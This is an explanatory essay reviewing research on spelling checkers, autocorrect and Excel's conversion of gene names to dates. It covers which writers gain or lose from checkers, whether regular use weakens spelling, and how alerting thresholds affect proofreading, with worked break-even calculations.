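This measure counts a wrong word only if the user notices it and changes it. Suppose two keyboards each get 50 words wrong in every 1,000. Users fix 40 of the first keyboard's errors but only 30 of the second's, because the second one's wrong words are more plausible. The second keyboard scores 3% instead of 4% and looks better, although it leaves 20 errors in the text instead of ten. Typing speed would not reveal the problem, since people who notice fewer errors spend less time fixing them. The new version of Google's keyboard may well have been more accurate, but some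 of the improvement on these two measures could have come from errors that users didn't notice.

Studies disagree on whether autocorrect speeds up typing. Palin and colleagues found that people who used autocorrect typed faster, though they may have differed from non-users in other ways. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) reports that people in the human data it used typed more slowly with autocorrect on. The researchers had expected autocorrect to help, and they suggest that their simulation may have overlooked errors that autocorrect creates or makes worse.

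Fixing an autocorrect error is often clumsy. In Kneifel and colleagues' study, 70% of participants pressed backspace repeatedly to delete the word, and only 15% tapped on the word to edit it. The researchers did not report how long the repairs took. Repairs presumably take longer when writers notice the error late, because they have to delete several correct words or move the cursor back.

Whether autocorrect saves time overall depends on how much a right change saves and how much a wrong one costs. If *S* is the time saved by a right change and *C* is the time needed to repair a wrong one, autocorrect saves time when the share of its changes that are right is greater than:

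*C* ÷ (*C* + *S*)

If a right change saves two seconds and repairing a wrong one takes six, for instance, autocorrect saves time overall only when more than 75% of its changes are right. A wrong change that nobody notices takes no time to repair, so a calculation based on typing speed would leave out any harm it does.

### Gene names that became dates

Automatic changes in spreadsheets are much easier to count. When a researcher types gene names into Microsoft Excel, the program changes SEPT2 to "2-Sep" and MARCH1 to "1-Mar", a problem biologists first described in 2004. Many biologists publish long lists of genes as Excel files alongside their articles, so anyone can check whether the names are intact.

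Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, wrote programs to search spreadsheets from 18 journals. If the first 20 rows of a column contained at least five known gene names, the programs treated the column as a gene list and searched all of it for dates and for numbers in scientific notation. The researchers then opened every suspect file to confirm the errors. They found 23,861 gene names converted to dates or numbers in 704 articles, an average of 34 per article.

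In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) repeated the search on a larger scale to see whether the publicity had helped. They screened 166,139 genomics articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and again checked the suspect files by hand.

| | Ziemann and colleagues | Abeysooriya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of publication | 2005–2015 | 2014–2020 |
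| Articles with gene lists in Excel | 3,597 | 11,117 |
| Articles with converted gene names | 704 | 3,436 |
| Share affected | 19.6% | 30.9% |

The second search covered a much wider range of journals and also looked for five-digit numbers, so its higher share of affected articles does not mean that researchers had become more careless. Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900, so a MARCH1 that became March 1, 2016 can end up as 42430 if someone later changes the cell's format. About 16% of the affected files in a subset of 2,160 had errors of this kind. The share of affected articles in the second search hardly changed between 2014 (30.1%) and 2020 (31.4%), so the warnings published in 2016 had no visible effect.

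Excel turns some gene names into dates, so the committee that names human genes eventually changed them. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. This only partly solved the problem, because old names remain in existing files and many other species still have names that Excel can convert. Abeysooriya and colleagues tested the gene names of organisms from fungi to vertebrates and found 1,544 that Excel turned into dates. The language setting matters too. AGO2 became "Aug-02" in some files, possibly because "ago" is short for August in Italian and Spanish. *Gene Updater*, a 2022 paper about a repair tool, reports that 50 to 100 articles a month still contained gene name errors.

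In 2021 Excel users could not turn off the date conversion, though they could prevent it by formatting cells as text before entering the data. In 2023 Microsoft added settings that disable several automatic conversions, including this one. Users have to change the settings themselves, so the option mainly helps people who already know about the problem.

When a researcher types the gene name SEPT2, Excel interprets it as a date and stores a number in place of the text, without checking the entry against a list of words. It does this because the entry looks like another type of data, whereas phone keyboards replace words because they are probably wrong. The error rate for gene names therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate of autocorrect.

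In both cases, the software makes a change without asking, the person carries on, and the result looks normal. A date, for example, is ordinary in a spreadsheet. Authors, reviewers and editors missed the spreadsheet errors. Some were in the first few lines of a file, which led Ziemann and colleagues to conclude that nobody had properly reviewed those files. Unnoticed changes are probably more common in spreadsheets than in prose, because people read their own sentences, but a gene list can have thousands of rows that nobody reads from top to bottom.

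Gene names are unusually easy to check by machine, because a date in a column of genes is almost always an error, and sorting the column brings the dates to the top. No similar search would find the wrong words that autocorrect leaves in prose, because a word like "fat" is usually what the writer meant.

Even these careful counts do not show how often people overlook an automatic change, because nobody recorded how many conversions researchers repaired before publication. In the 2016 survey, Excel might have converted names only in the 704 affected articles, in which case every team whose names were converted missed at least one conversion. Or it might have converted names in all 3,597 articles, in which case about 80% of the teams repaired every conversion. Among teams whose names were converted, the share that missed at least one conversion could be anywhere from about 20% to 100%.

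There is not even a range for how often writers leave wrong autocorrect changes in place, because stories about Cupertino and Vive Kendra don't include a count of the documents in which someone caught the error. A typing experiment could measure this. Researchers would give people set sentences to type, so that the intended words were known, and ask them to correct mistakes as they normally would. From a log of every tap and replacement, the researchers could count how many wrong changes the keyboard made and how many remained at the end. Ouyang and colleagues used set sentences, but told participants not to worry about fixing anything.

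## Which writers gain from a checker and which lose

A checker can make a writer worse at finding the errors it misses and still improve the text, because it also marks errors the writer would have overlooked. Skilled writers overlook fewer errors, so they have less to gain. In the Pittsburgh experiment, they did worse on the errors the checker missed when it was on, but that alone doesn't show they would be better off without one. Whether a checker helps depends on how many errors it marks, how much worse the writer's own searching gets, and how many false alarms the writer accepts.

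### The break-even point

Let *s* be the share of misspellings that the checker marks, *h*₀ the share that the writer finds and corrects unaided, and *h*₁ the share of unmarked misspellings that the writer finds with the checker on. If the writer correctly fixes every marked error, the only misspellings left are unmarked ones that the writer overlooks. The checker then reduces the number of misspellings when:

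(1 − *s*) × (1 − *h*₁) < 1 − *h*₀

The left side is the share of misspellings that remain with the checker on, and the right side is the share that remain without it. A writer who searches just as well with the checker on gains whenever it marks an error they would have missed. For a writer who stops searching, *h*₁ is zero and the condition becomes *s* > *h*₀, so the checker helps only if it finds more misspellings than the writer would alone. A checker that marks 70% of misspellings would help such a writer if they normally find half of them, but harm one who normally finds 80%.

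False alarms can also introduce errors when writers accept them. In an invented example, a text has 20 misspellings, and the checker marks 14 of them. It also marks three correct words. If each writer accepts 60% of these false alarms, that adds an average of 1.8 errors to the text.

| | Skilled writer | Weaker writer |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings found unaided | 80% | 50% |
| Unmarked misspellings found with the checker on | 60% | 30% |
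| **Errors left unaided** | **4** | **10** |
| Misspellings left with the checker on | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Errors added by accepting false alarms | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| **Total errors with the checker on** | **4.2** | **6** |

With the checker, both writers' chance of finding an unmarked error falls by 20 percentage points. The weaker writer still ends up with four fewer errors, but the skilled writer ends up with slightly more. The skilled writer's misspellings fall from 4 to 2.4 despite the reduced vigilance, but accepting false alarms adds enough errors to outweigh that gain. If the skilled writer accepted only half of the false alarms, they would end up with slightly fewer errors than without the checker.

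The weaker writer gains more from the checker because a mark helps only on an error that the writer would otherwise have left. Of the 14 marked misspellings, the skilled writer would have left 2.8 and the weaker writer 7. With the checker, both writers also leave 1.2 more unmarked misspellings and end up with 1.8 wrong corrections.

With these false alarms, the checker would need to mark more than 72.5% of misspellings to help the skilled writer, but only about 41% to help the weaker one. The 70% in the example is realistic for an older checker. *Spelling Checkers and Students with Learning Disabilities* (MacArthur, 1996) reports that checkers missed about 30% of the errors made by students in grades 5 to 7. In the Pittsburgh letter, Word marked only half of the real errors among the test items. At that rate, the skilled writer in the example would only break even if there were no false alarms,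 and Word raised many in the letter.

### Harder errors and marks that nobody fixes

The biggest simplification is treating all misspellings as equally easy to find. Real checkers tend to miss the errors that people also find difficult, especially real-word errors. Gadala and colleagues built this tendency into their simulated checker, which at its higher threshold marked only two of the seven wrong homophones in each passage but most of the other misspellings.

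Suppose the skilled writer in the example still finds 16 of the 20 misspellings unaided. These include 13 of the 14 that the checker marks, but only three of the six it misses. With the checker on, the writer corrects the one marked error they would have missed, but searches less and finds only two of the six unmarked errors. False alarms add 1.8 errors, so the writer ends up with 5.8 instead of four. Suppose the weaker writer finds nine of the marked errors and one of the unmarked ones unaided, and none of the unmarked ones with the checker on. The total then falls from ten to 7.8, so this writer still gains, but only about half as much as before.

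The calculation also assumes that writers fix every marked error, but participants in the study by Gadala and colleagues left many uncorrected. The four passages contained 60 misspellings, and the simulated checker marked 47 of them. Participants in the lower half on the dictation test failed to correct 36.4 misspellings on average, and those in the upper half failed to correct 23. Even if they missed all 13 unmarked misspellings, the weaker spellers left an average of at least 23 marked ones uncorrected, and the stronger spellers at least ten. Participants had only six or nine minutes for each passage, and the checker offered no suggestions, so a mark was of limited use to someone who didn't know the correct spelling.

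If *f* is the share of marked misspellings that the writer fixes, the condition for a reduction in misspellings becomes:

*s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *h*₁ > *h*₀

In the first example, after allowing for false alarms, the weaker writer gains only if they fix more than about 71% of the marked errors. Writers who can't do that may be better off finding the errors they know how to fix.

This may be why more marks did not always help the people who made the most errors. Gadala and colleagues compared two alerting thresholds, keeping the total number of checker mistakes the same. The lower threshold produced more correct marks but also more false alarms. On easy passages, the stronger editors left about 30% fewer errors with the lower threshold, while the weaker editors did better with the higher one. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the lower threshold, and the stronger editors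 did about equally well with both. The interaction between ability and threshold on easy passages was statistically significant under only one of the two scoring rules, and only when the researchers measured ability by performance on the editing task itself. The experiment had no unaided condition, so it shows which threshold suited each group better but not whether either group needed a checker.

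### From partial help to nearly perfect spelling

Early checkers often failed to suggest the right word. *Use of Spellcheck in Text Production by College Students with Dyslexia* (O'Rourke, Connelly and colleagues, 2020) describes a test by Pedler (2001) on 577 misspellings, most of them by people who struggled with spelling. The checker in Word 97 marked 55% of the errors and offered the right word. It left 20% unmarked and marked the rest without offering the right word.

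In one of MacArthur's experiments, 27 students aged 11 to 14 with learning disabilities wrote essays in which they misspelled 13.4% of the words. A week later, they corrected 9% of their errors without a checker and 37% with one. According to O'Rourke and colleagues, the students fixed only about 58% of the errors that the checker marked, partly because its suggestions lacked the right word for 41.6% of those errors.

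That is well below the 71% that the weaker writer in the example needed, but these students still gained because they could correct so little on their own that they had almost no vigilance to lose. If the checker marked 63% of the errors and they fixed 58% of those, they would correct about 37% of all errors without finding any unmarked ones.

College students with learning disabilities also made fewer spelling errors with a checker. *The Effect of Five Proofreading Conditions on the Spelling Performance* (1997) tested 12 such students writing by hand or on a word processor, with and without aids. A built-in checker reduced their errors significantly, as did a printed dictionary, a handheld checker and a word processor without a checker. None of these raised the students' average accuracy to the level of their nondisabled peers.

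O'Rourke and colleagues tested whether a newer checker would do better. They recruited 18 students with dyslexia and 18 without it at a British university. On a dictated spelling test, the students with dyslexia averaged 26.8 out of 42 and the others 32.7. Each student wrote two 15-minute essays in Word 2013, one with the spelling checker on and one with it off. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions and the essay topics. With the checker on, Word underlined misspellings as the students typed, so they could correct a word while they still remembered what they had meant.

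The table shows wrong words as a share of all the words in the final essays. The last row adds the two kinds together.

| | Dyslexia, checker off | Dyslexia, checker on | No dyslexia, checker off | No dyslexia, checker on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 4.35% | 0.03% | 0.82% | 0.17% |
| Real-word errors | 0.39% | 0.98% | 0.35% | 0.32% |
| All wrong words | 4.74% | 1.01% | 1.17% | 0.49% |

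Students with dyslexia gained much more from the checker than other students did. In a 300-word essay, it reduced the number of wrong words from about 14 to three for students with dyslexia, and from 3.5 to 1.5 for the others. With the checker on, the students with dyslexia left slightly fewer misspellings than the others but still had more wrong words overall.

Real-word errors among the students with dyslexia more than doubled, from about one per essay to two or three. The paper reports this increase as significant, though some of the statistics given for it are inconsistent with one another. O'Rourke and colleagues suggest that students sometimes picked the wrong word from the suggestions, or clicked on the first one without reading it properly. One student wrote "mental arrhythmia", almost certainly meaning "mental arithmetic". If wrong choices caused the whole increase, roughly one in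 seven of the misspellings that the checker helped remove became a real-word error. The researchers did not record what students clicked on, so this explanation cannot be confirmed from the essays alone.

These students still benefited overall, because they removed about 13 misspellings per 300 words and gained fewer than two real-word errors. Removing misspellings can also improve a writer's marks. Studies that O'Rourke and colleagues review found that assessors gave lower marks to essays with spelling errors than to the same essays without them. Rello, Ballesteros and Bigham (2015) built a checker called Real Check to catch real-word errors too. They estimate that these make up nearly 20% of the errors made by people with dyslexia. In an experiment with 34 people, half of whom had dyslexia, those with dyslexia corrected sentences more accurately and faster when they used Real Check.

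College students with dyslexia may have milder difficulties than other people with dyslexia, so their misspellings may be closer to the intended words. Someone who writes "vrnegest" for "varnished", an example from Pedler's data, would probably get less help from a checker's suggestions.

### What happened to good spellers

The students without dyslexia, who were the more skilled writers, made about four-fifths fewer misspellings with the checker and almost the same number of real-word errors. Word's spelling checker did not mark real-word errors, so these should have increased if using it had made the students read less carefully. This result conflicts with the idea that better writers always do worse on the errors a checker misses.

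It is not strong evidence against the Pittsburgh result, however, because the group had only 18 students, who made about one real-word error per essay. A moderate rise could easily have gone unnoticed, although a doubling would probably have been visible. The students were also writing under a time limit, so they may have done little proofreading in either condition, which would leave little for a checker to reduce. They were ordinary first-year psychology students, whom the researchers chose because they had no reading or writing difficulties, not because they wrote especially well.

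Adriana Riano and Sara Margolin compared good and poor spellers more directly in their 2017 experiment with 64 college students, published in Written Language & Literacy as *But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled*. Correcting someone else's story, one task in the experiment, resembles the Pittsburgh task, while writing their own story from a picture is closer to what O'Rourke's students did.

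Poor spellers gained more from the checker than good spellers did when correcting the prepared story. In the stories that students wrote themselves, good spellers benefited too. Homophone errors did not fall, which suggests that the students did not put the effort they saved on ordinary misspellings into looking for homophone errors.

Riano and Margolin concluded that poor spellers, who more often reported making less effort with the checker, may need it most but also run the greatest risk of treating it as their only proofreading. If the weaker writer in the first example stopped searching entirely and left all six unmarked misspellings, the total would still be 7.8, including false alarms, compared with ten unaided. The skilled writer would also end up with 7.8, but would have left only four without the checker. Reduced effort therefore does less harm to the people who reported it more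 often.

In both the 2017 and the Pittsburgh results, weaker writers gained more on errors the checker marked, but the 2017 results do not show a loss among good spellers like the one in Pittsburgh. The tasks and the measures of skill differed, though.

A checker may also affect how much people write. In *A preliminary look at the impact of spell checker use*, 61 adult learners of English did two writing tasks, and half of them, chosen at random, had access to a spelling checker. Those who used it made fewer spelling errors than those who didn't, but wrote fewer words and worked more slowly on one of the tasks. Those with access chose whether to use it, so the users may have been more careful writers to begin with, although their general English proficiency was similar. O'Rourke and colleagues found no significant effect on the length of their students' essays.

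### Effects on whole essays

Fewer spelling errors don't necessarily make an essay noticeably better. O'Rourke and colleagues tested whether the checker had freed their students to think about other things. They corrected all the spelling and real-word errors in the students' essays, then had raters score the essays from 1 to 6. Scores were about 0.3 points higher with the checker on in both groups, but the difference was not statistically significant.

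McCarthy, Roscoe and colleagues (2022), in *Automated writing evaluation*, studied the same question with 119 high-school students, most of them native speakers of English. Each student wrote six persuasive essays in a program called Writing Pal, with 25 minutes to draft each essay and ten to revise it. After each first draft, every student received advice on matters such as structure and evidence. The researchers randomly selected 59 students to also have buttons for checking spelling and grammar, which they could use while drafting and revising. The other 60 received only the advice.

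On the first draft of the first essay, before anyone had received advice, the checkers made no detectable difference to any of the ten scores that trained raters gave. Overall quality improved by about 0.14 points on a six-point scale when students revised, but students with checkers did not improve significantly more than the others. The checkers did affect some of the more specific scores. The table shows the average improvement from first draft to revision.

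| What the raters scored | With checkers | Advice only |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, style and mechanics | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Word choice | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Voice | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Conclusion | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Organization | 0.23 | 0.07 |

These gains are modest. For grammar, style and mechanics, the extra 0.16 points are about a fifth of the standard deviation among native speakers. On sentence structure, the students without checkers improved slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance.

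Surprisingly, the largest difference was in conclusions, which a spelling checker doesn't directly improve. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that students with checkers dealt with their mechanical errors quickly and had more time to finish their essays. Three of the four students whose revisions they describe in detail had markedly improved their conclusions. One added a new closing paragraph and accepted five spelling corrections, but ignored the grammar checker when it flagged "Who cares if they laugh at you" as a possible question. Another checked spelling only once during revision, to fix "loyaly", but made several other grammar and punctuation repairs unprompted, so that student had clearly not stopped looking for errors. However, the researchers picked these students because their essays had improved, so the examples do not show how the whole group behaved.

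The experiment also indirectly tests whether stronger students gain less from checkers. All the students took a standardized reading test, and better readers wrote better essays. If checkers mainly held back skilled writers, good readers should have had a smaller advantage in the group with checkers. Their advantage was slightly smaller in that group on all six specific scores for which McCarthy and colleagues report this comparison, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The six scores also came from the same essays and raters, so they are much weaker evidence than six independent results. For grammar, style and mechanics, the estimated advantage of scoring one standard deviation higher in reading was only about 0.04 points larger without checkers, with an uncertainty range from 0.12 points smaller to 0.21 points larger.

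This does not settle whether skilled writers lose from using a checker. Raters scored the essays but did not count the remaining errors, so the experiment cannot separate errors the checkers marked from errors they missed. A student who fixed several marked misspellings but overlooked one extra real-word error would probably have received the same or a better score for mechanics. The students also had to press a button to see any marks, so they could proofread unaided first, whereas Word by default underlines errors from the start.

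## Whether regular use weakens spelling skill

People who worry about checkers often don't distinguish between proofreading less carefully while using one and spelling worse without it. The Pittsburgh experiment concerns the first. A student who left "rolls" in the letter with the checker on might have corrected it a minute later with the checker off. To find out whether checkers weaken spelling skill, researchers have to let some people use one and then test everyone without it.

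Most experiments with spelling checkers have found that people learn spellings from the corrections they see. A 2026 study found worse results among some people who said they used checkers regularly, but it can't show that the checkers were the cause. All of these studies lasted minutes or days, so the effect of using a checker for years is unknown.

Regular use could weaken spelling skill because writers practice a spelling each time they recall it, and a checker may spare them the effort. *Tools That Teach Too* (Fleming, 2019) reviews evidence of similar losses with other technology. People who follow a GPS device learn less about their route, and people remember facts less well if they believe a computer has stored the facts. But a checker also shows writers the right spelling, often seconds after they got it wrong, so it may also teach them to spell.

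### Learning from corrections

Blázquez-Carretero and Woore (2021), in *Can a ‘pedagogical’ spellchecker improve spelling accuracy in L2 Spanish?*, describe an experiment by Lin, Liu and Paas (2017) in which 88 Taiwanese university students of English proofread a text containing 23 common misspellings. One group had no help, a second saw the errors underlined in red, a third had the underlines and a drop-down list of suggestions, and a fourth had the underlines and a computerized dictionary. All four groups took unaided tests on similar passages before the task, after it and a day later.

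Immediately after the session, the three groups that had seen underlines were better than the unaided group at detecting and correcting errors. A day later, all three were still better at detecting errors, but only the students who had used the list or the dictionary were still better at correcting them. This may be because an underline shows that a word is wrong without supplying the right spelling.

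The students could therefore still notice these errors once the underlines were gone. But they had probably learned that particular spellings were wrong, not how to read more carefully in general.

Fleming's five experiments compared checkers with autocorrect. Participants copied out passages full of misspellings such as "freind" and "Portugese", correcting them as they went. They did this unaided, then with a tool, then unaided again.

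In the first experiment, 18 students used either the checker or autocorrect in Microsoft Word. The checker group made 37% fewer errors in the final round than the autocorrect group (confidence interval about 10% to 57%). But Word's autocorrect had left some misspellings in place, so those students had seen fewer correct spellings. Fleming then built a version of autocorrect that nearly always supplied the right word. In the next three experiments, with 114 people in all, there was no reliable difference between autocorrect and a checker.

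One of those experiments also included a group that received no help, and it used 60 difficult words from a spelling contest for adults. With first-round scores taken into account, people who had used a checker spelled 2.2 times as many words correctly at the end as the unaided group, and people who had used autocorrect spelled 1.8 times as many.

The last experiment divided 126 people among seven conditions. One group had no spelling aid, and another copied a passage that had no errors. Three groups used an ordinary checker, autocorrect, or autocorrect that highlighted its changes. The other two used modified checkers that showed the correct spelling but made people type it themselves. One of these checkers deleted the misspelling, so people had to type the whole word, while the other left it on the screen for them to edit. The table shows the ratio of the number of words each group spelled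 correctly in the final round to the unaided group's number, adjusted for earlier scores.

| What people did in the middle round | Correct words at the end, relative to no help |
|---|---|
| Copied a correct passage | 2.3 |
| Used an ordinary checker | 2.8 |
| Used autocorrect with highlighting | 2.8 |
| Used ordinary autocorrect | 2.9 |
| Saw the right spelling and typed the whole word | 3.4 |
| Saw the right spelling and edited the misspelling | 3.8 |

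Every other group did better than the unaided one, but only those who edited the misspelling did significantly better than those who copied correct text. The pattern was the same on a passage that used the same words in a new context. Fleming suggests that keeping the misspelling in view helped people understand what was wrong with it. For example, someone editing "gymkana" into "gymkhana" has to work out where the "h" goes, while someone clicking on a suggestion only has to recognize the word.

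The results for the ordinary tools suggest that people learned mainly from seeing the right spellings, regardless of the source. This limits the comparison with unaided work, because the unaided group had no way to find out the answers, while a writer without a checker can look a word up. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the dictionary group also kept its gains. A checker may therefore teach more than having no feedback, but no more than the habits it replaces, such as looking words up.

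Fleming's method may also have made the tools look better than they are. Fleming excluded anyone who spelled fewer than 90% of the words correctly while using a tool, but set no such cut-off for the unaided group. Careless participants could therefore have stayed in the unaided group and lowered its average. The people who copied correct text did have to meet the cut-off, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison with them. Fleming acknowledges that the opening test may have encouraged people to learn the words deliberately. Because the same misspellings appeared in every round, the experiments show that people learned those words, not that they became better spellers overall.

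### New words and spelling rules

Blázquez-Carretero and Woore tested whether learners could apply what they had learned from a checker to new words. They recruited 107 adults taking summer Spanish courses in Spain, most of them English speakers. On five consecutive days, the learners typed 17 short sentences that they heard. One group used Word with its checker and autocorrect, and another used a plain text editor with neither.

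The remaining group used a checker designed to teach learners of Spanish. When someone typed "differente" for "diferente", it showed the right spelling, the rule that no Spanish word contains "ff", and other words that follow the rule, such as "oficina".

The researchers tested everyone without a checker before the five days and again three days after they ended. Each test covered 26 spelling patterns that learners often get wrong, mostly using words that did not appear in the daily exercises. The table shows the average number of errors on those patterns among the 82 people who took both tests.

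| Used during the week | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching checker | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| Word | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| No checker | 10.5 | 8.8 |

Everyone was also taking four hours of Spanish lessons a day, which may be why even the group without a checker improved a little. The teaching checker's group did significantly better than the other two. Word's group did no worse than the group without a checker, but not significantly better. The teaching checker's explanations may be why its group did better, since a learner who knows the rule about "ff" can apply it to words that no checker has corrected.

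The researchers had planned another test a week later, but nearly half of the original participants had dropped out by then. In the group without a checker, those who dropped out had been much weaker spellers at the start than those who stayed. Blázquez-Carretero and Woore therefore left the later test out of their main analysis, so the experiment does not show how long the gains lasted.

### Whether autocorrect hides the lesson

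Word automatically corrected errors in half of the Spanish patterns and only underlined errors in the rest. Its users improved significantly on the underlined patterns but not on the autocorrected ones. Blázquez-Carretero and Woore think autocorrect acts too quickly for learners to notice their mistakes, and suggest learners turn it off.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The fact that one improvement was significant and the other was not does not show that the two differ. On the autocorrected patterns, the Word group's errors fell by 1.1, compared with 0.6 in the group with no checker. On the underlined patterns, they fell by about 1.7, compared with 0.9. (The paper's table seems to swap the two checker groups' final averages for these patterns, since the figures match the totals only when switched back.) Word's advantage over no checker was therefore about 0.5 errors where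 it autocorrected and 0.8 where it underlined, a small difference for groups of fewer than 30 people.

Fleming found that people learned about as much from autocorrect as from a checker, but the experiments made autocorrect's changes easier to notice. Participants were copying printed misspellings and knew they had to correct them. Someone typing a message has no such warning and may be looking at the keys when the word changes. Writers can learn a spelling from autocorrect only if they see the correction, so they probably learn less from it in everyday typing than participants did in these experiments.

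### Worse results among some regular users

In *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword*, Wei and Nishimoto (2026) asked 88 native English speakers whether they used spell-checking tools in their daily work or studies, rather than giving them a tool. About half said yes.

The participants listened to 50 sentences and, without a checker, typed the missing word in each. The program then underlined their errors, and they could click any error to see the right spelling. About five minutes later they took the same test again.

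Wei and Nishimoto scored each person on what they call awareness, the share of first-test errors that the person both clicked on and got right the second time. They then split the participants at the median score, 52%. The table shows the average number of errors on the retest.

| | Said they used a checker | Said they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and corrected few errors | 7.74 (23 people) | 3.00 (21 people) |
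| Reviewed and corrected most errors | 1.70 (20 people) | 1.04 (24 people) |

Among people who had reviewed and corrected few of their errors, checker users made 4.74 more errors than non-users. Among people who had reviewed and corrected more, the difference was 0.66 and could easily be due to chance. Wei and Nishimoto suggest that people with low awareness accept a checker's corrections passively and learn nothing from them. This explanation would fit Riano and Margolin's experiment with college students, in which poor spellers were more likely than good spellers to report making less effort with a checker.

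The effect size of 1.07 in the paper's abstract compares checker users with low awareness to checker users with high awareness. It can mislead readers about the gap between users and non-users with low awareness, for which the effect size is 0.77.

The most obvious objection is that poor spellers have more reason to use a checker. Wei and Nishimoto acknowledge this possibility, but argue that it should have produced a difference in both awareness groups, not mainly in one. However, the high-awareness group corrected most of its errors between the tests, so even a large initial difference would have nearly disappeared.

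The paper's averages show how this could happen. On the retest, people in the low-awareness group made 60% as many errors as on the first test, while those in the high-awareness group made 21% as many. Suppose that in both groups checker users started with ten errors and non-users with six, and that checkers had no effect on anyone's spelling.

| | Users, first test | Non-users, first test | Users, retest | Non-users, retest | Difference on retest |
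|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low awareness | 10 | 6 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| High awareness | 10 | 6 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Poor spellers' preference for checkers would then look like harm concentrated among people with low awareness. This preference would explain the whole gap of 4.74 errors only if the users in that group had started with about 13 errors and the non-users with about five. A difference that big can't be ruled out, because the paper does not report first-test errors separately for users and non-users.

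Wei and Nishimoto write that they controlled for first-test scores, which predicted about two-thirds of the variation in retest errors. But the analysis they report for the difference between the groups cannot have included this control, because it has 84 degrees of freedom, the number left after estimating four group averages from 88 people.

The awareness score also partly measures the result. Someone who makes ten errors, looks at all ten corrections and remembers only three scores 30%. The other seven errors put that person in the low group and then count against the group on the retest. The low group therefore did poorly partly because of how the researchers formed it. "Awareness" is also a questionable name, because a person can know that a word is wrong and still forget the correction.

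Finally, the statistical support is weak. The test of whether the gap between users and non-users differed by awareness (the interaction) had a *p* value of .050, right at the usual threshold for significance. Adjusting for first-test scores could easily move it to either side.

Even a convincing result on the retest would mainly show how well people use corrections five minutes after seeing them. If years of using a checker had weakened someone's spelling, the effect should have appeared on the first test, before the program gave any feedback. Comparing users and non-users on that test would have addressed the question more directly, though it would not have shown whether the poor spelling or the checker use came first.

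### What years of use might do

In *Use of predictive text in text messaging*, Waldron, Wood and Kemp studied primary school, secondary school and university students over a year. Secondary school students who used predictive text, which suggests words as people type, made more genuine spelling errors than those who did not. The study lasted much longer than any of the experiments, but this comparison has the same weakness as Wei and Nishimoto's, since students who find spelling hard may be more likely to want suggestions.

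The short experiments avoid that problem by assigning people to tools, but they could easily miss a slow loss. As an invented example, suppose a checker teaches a writer 20 spellings in the first month and none after that, because the writer has by then learned the words they most often got wrong. If the writer also forgets three other spellings a month for lack of practice, they will know 17 more spellings after one month than when they started, but 16 fewer after a year. An experiment lasting a week would detect only the early gain.

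The adults in these experiments had also grown up with checkers or used them for years, so taking the tool away for half an hour can't show how well they would spell if they had learned to write without one. Regular use may affect children quite differently, because they could fail to learn a spelling, while adults would have to forget one they already know.

Checkers might also affect spelling by changing what schools teach. Pan, Rickard and Bjork (2021) report growing doubts about the value of spelling skills, including among teachers and school administrators, and say that a common justification is the spread of spellcheck and autocorrect. If schools taught less spelling for this reason, children's spelling could get worse even if using a checker did not harm it. An experiment that gives checkers to only some students in a class would miss this effect, because the whole class would receive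 the same lessons.

Wei and Nishimoto call for studies that assign tools at random and follow people over time. For example, researchers could randomly assign school classes to write with or without a checker for several years, giving them all the same spelling lessons and access to dictionaries. Software could record how much each child actually used a checker, since many would also have one on a phone at home.

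The researchers would need to test every child with all tools off, at the start and at intervals afterwards. Dictation would show whether the children knew the spellings, and a proofreading task using words they had just spelled correctly would show whether they noticed errors. Both tests are needed because a child used to underlines might proofread carelessly without having forgotten any spellings. The dictation should include words the checker had corrected for the child, words it had never marked, and new words that follow the same rules. If using a checker improves children's spelling of the words it corrects but weakens their spelling of others, a single total score could hide both effects.

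Such a study would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 would be small for one child but could matter across a school system, and detecting it would take about 400 children in each group. Assigning whole classes would raise the number, because children in the same class tend to resemble one another. The study would also need more children if it lost participants at a rate close to that of the Spanish experiment.

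A study of adults would be easier to run. Researchers could ask a random half of a group of regular users to turn off their checkers and autocorrect for six months, then give everyone a dictation. If that half spelled better, regular use had probably weakened their spelling, and at least some of the loss was reversible. If they spelled worse, the corrections had been helping to maintain their spelling. If there was no difference, six months might have been too short to undo the effects of many years of use.

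## What gets writers to check again

The Pittsburgh researchers suggested a warning label for checkers but did not test one. Since then, researchers have tried changing the threshold for alerts, telling people to be skeptical, teaching a proofreading routine and highlighting automatic changes. The most encouraging results come from a routine in which students reread their text after running the checker, and from reading aloud, but the evidence for both is thin. Only three students learned the routine, and the reading-aloud experiment did not compare work with and without a checker. Telling people to be skeptical had almost no effect in a test with images, and nobody appears to have run a comparable test on proofreading.

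### Changing the alerting threshold

Lowering a checker's alerting threshold leaves fewer errors for writers to find on their own, but the extra false alarms can lead them to introduce errors into correct text or ignore the checker's marks. Gadala and colleagues tested whether the best threshold depends on the writer and the text.

The 47 participants each edited two easy and two difficult passages of about 650 words, one easy and one difficult at each threshold. The researchers presented the two thresholds as two different checkers and told everyone that the marks could be wrong and that some errors would not be marked. The last row of the table includes correct words that participants changed to wrong ones.

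| Per passage | Easy, lower threshold | Easy, higher threshold | Difficult, lower threshold | Difficult, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings marked | 13 | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| Misspellings missed | 0 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| False alarms | 9 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| Average errors left | 6.8 | 7.5 | 11.6 | 12.0 |

At the lower threshold, the checker marked every misspelling, but participants left almost as many errors on average as they did at the higher threshold, where it marked fewer.

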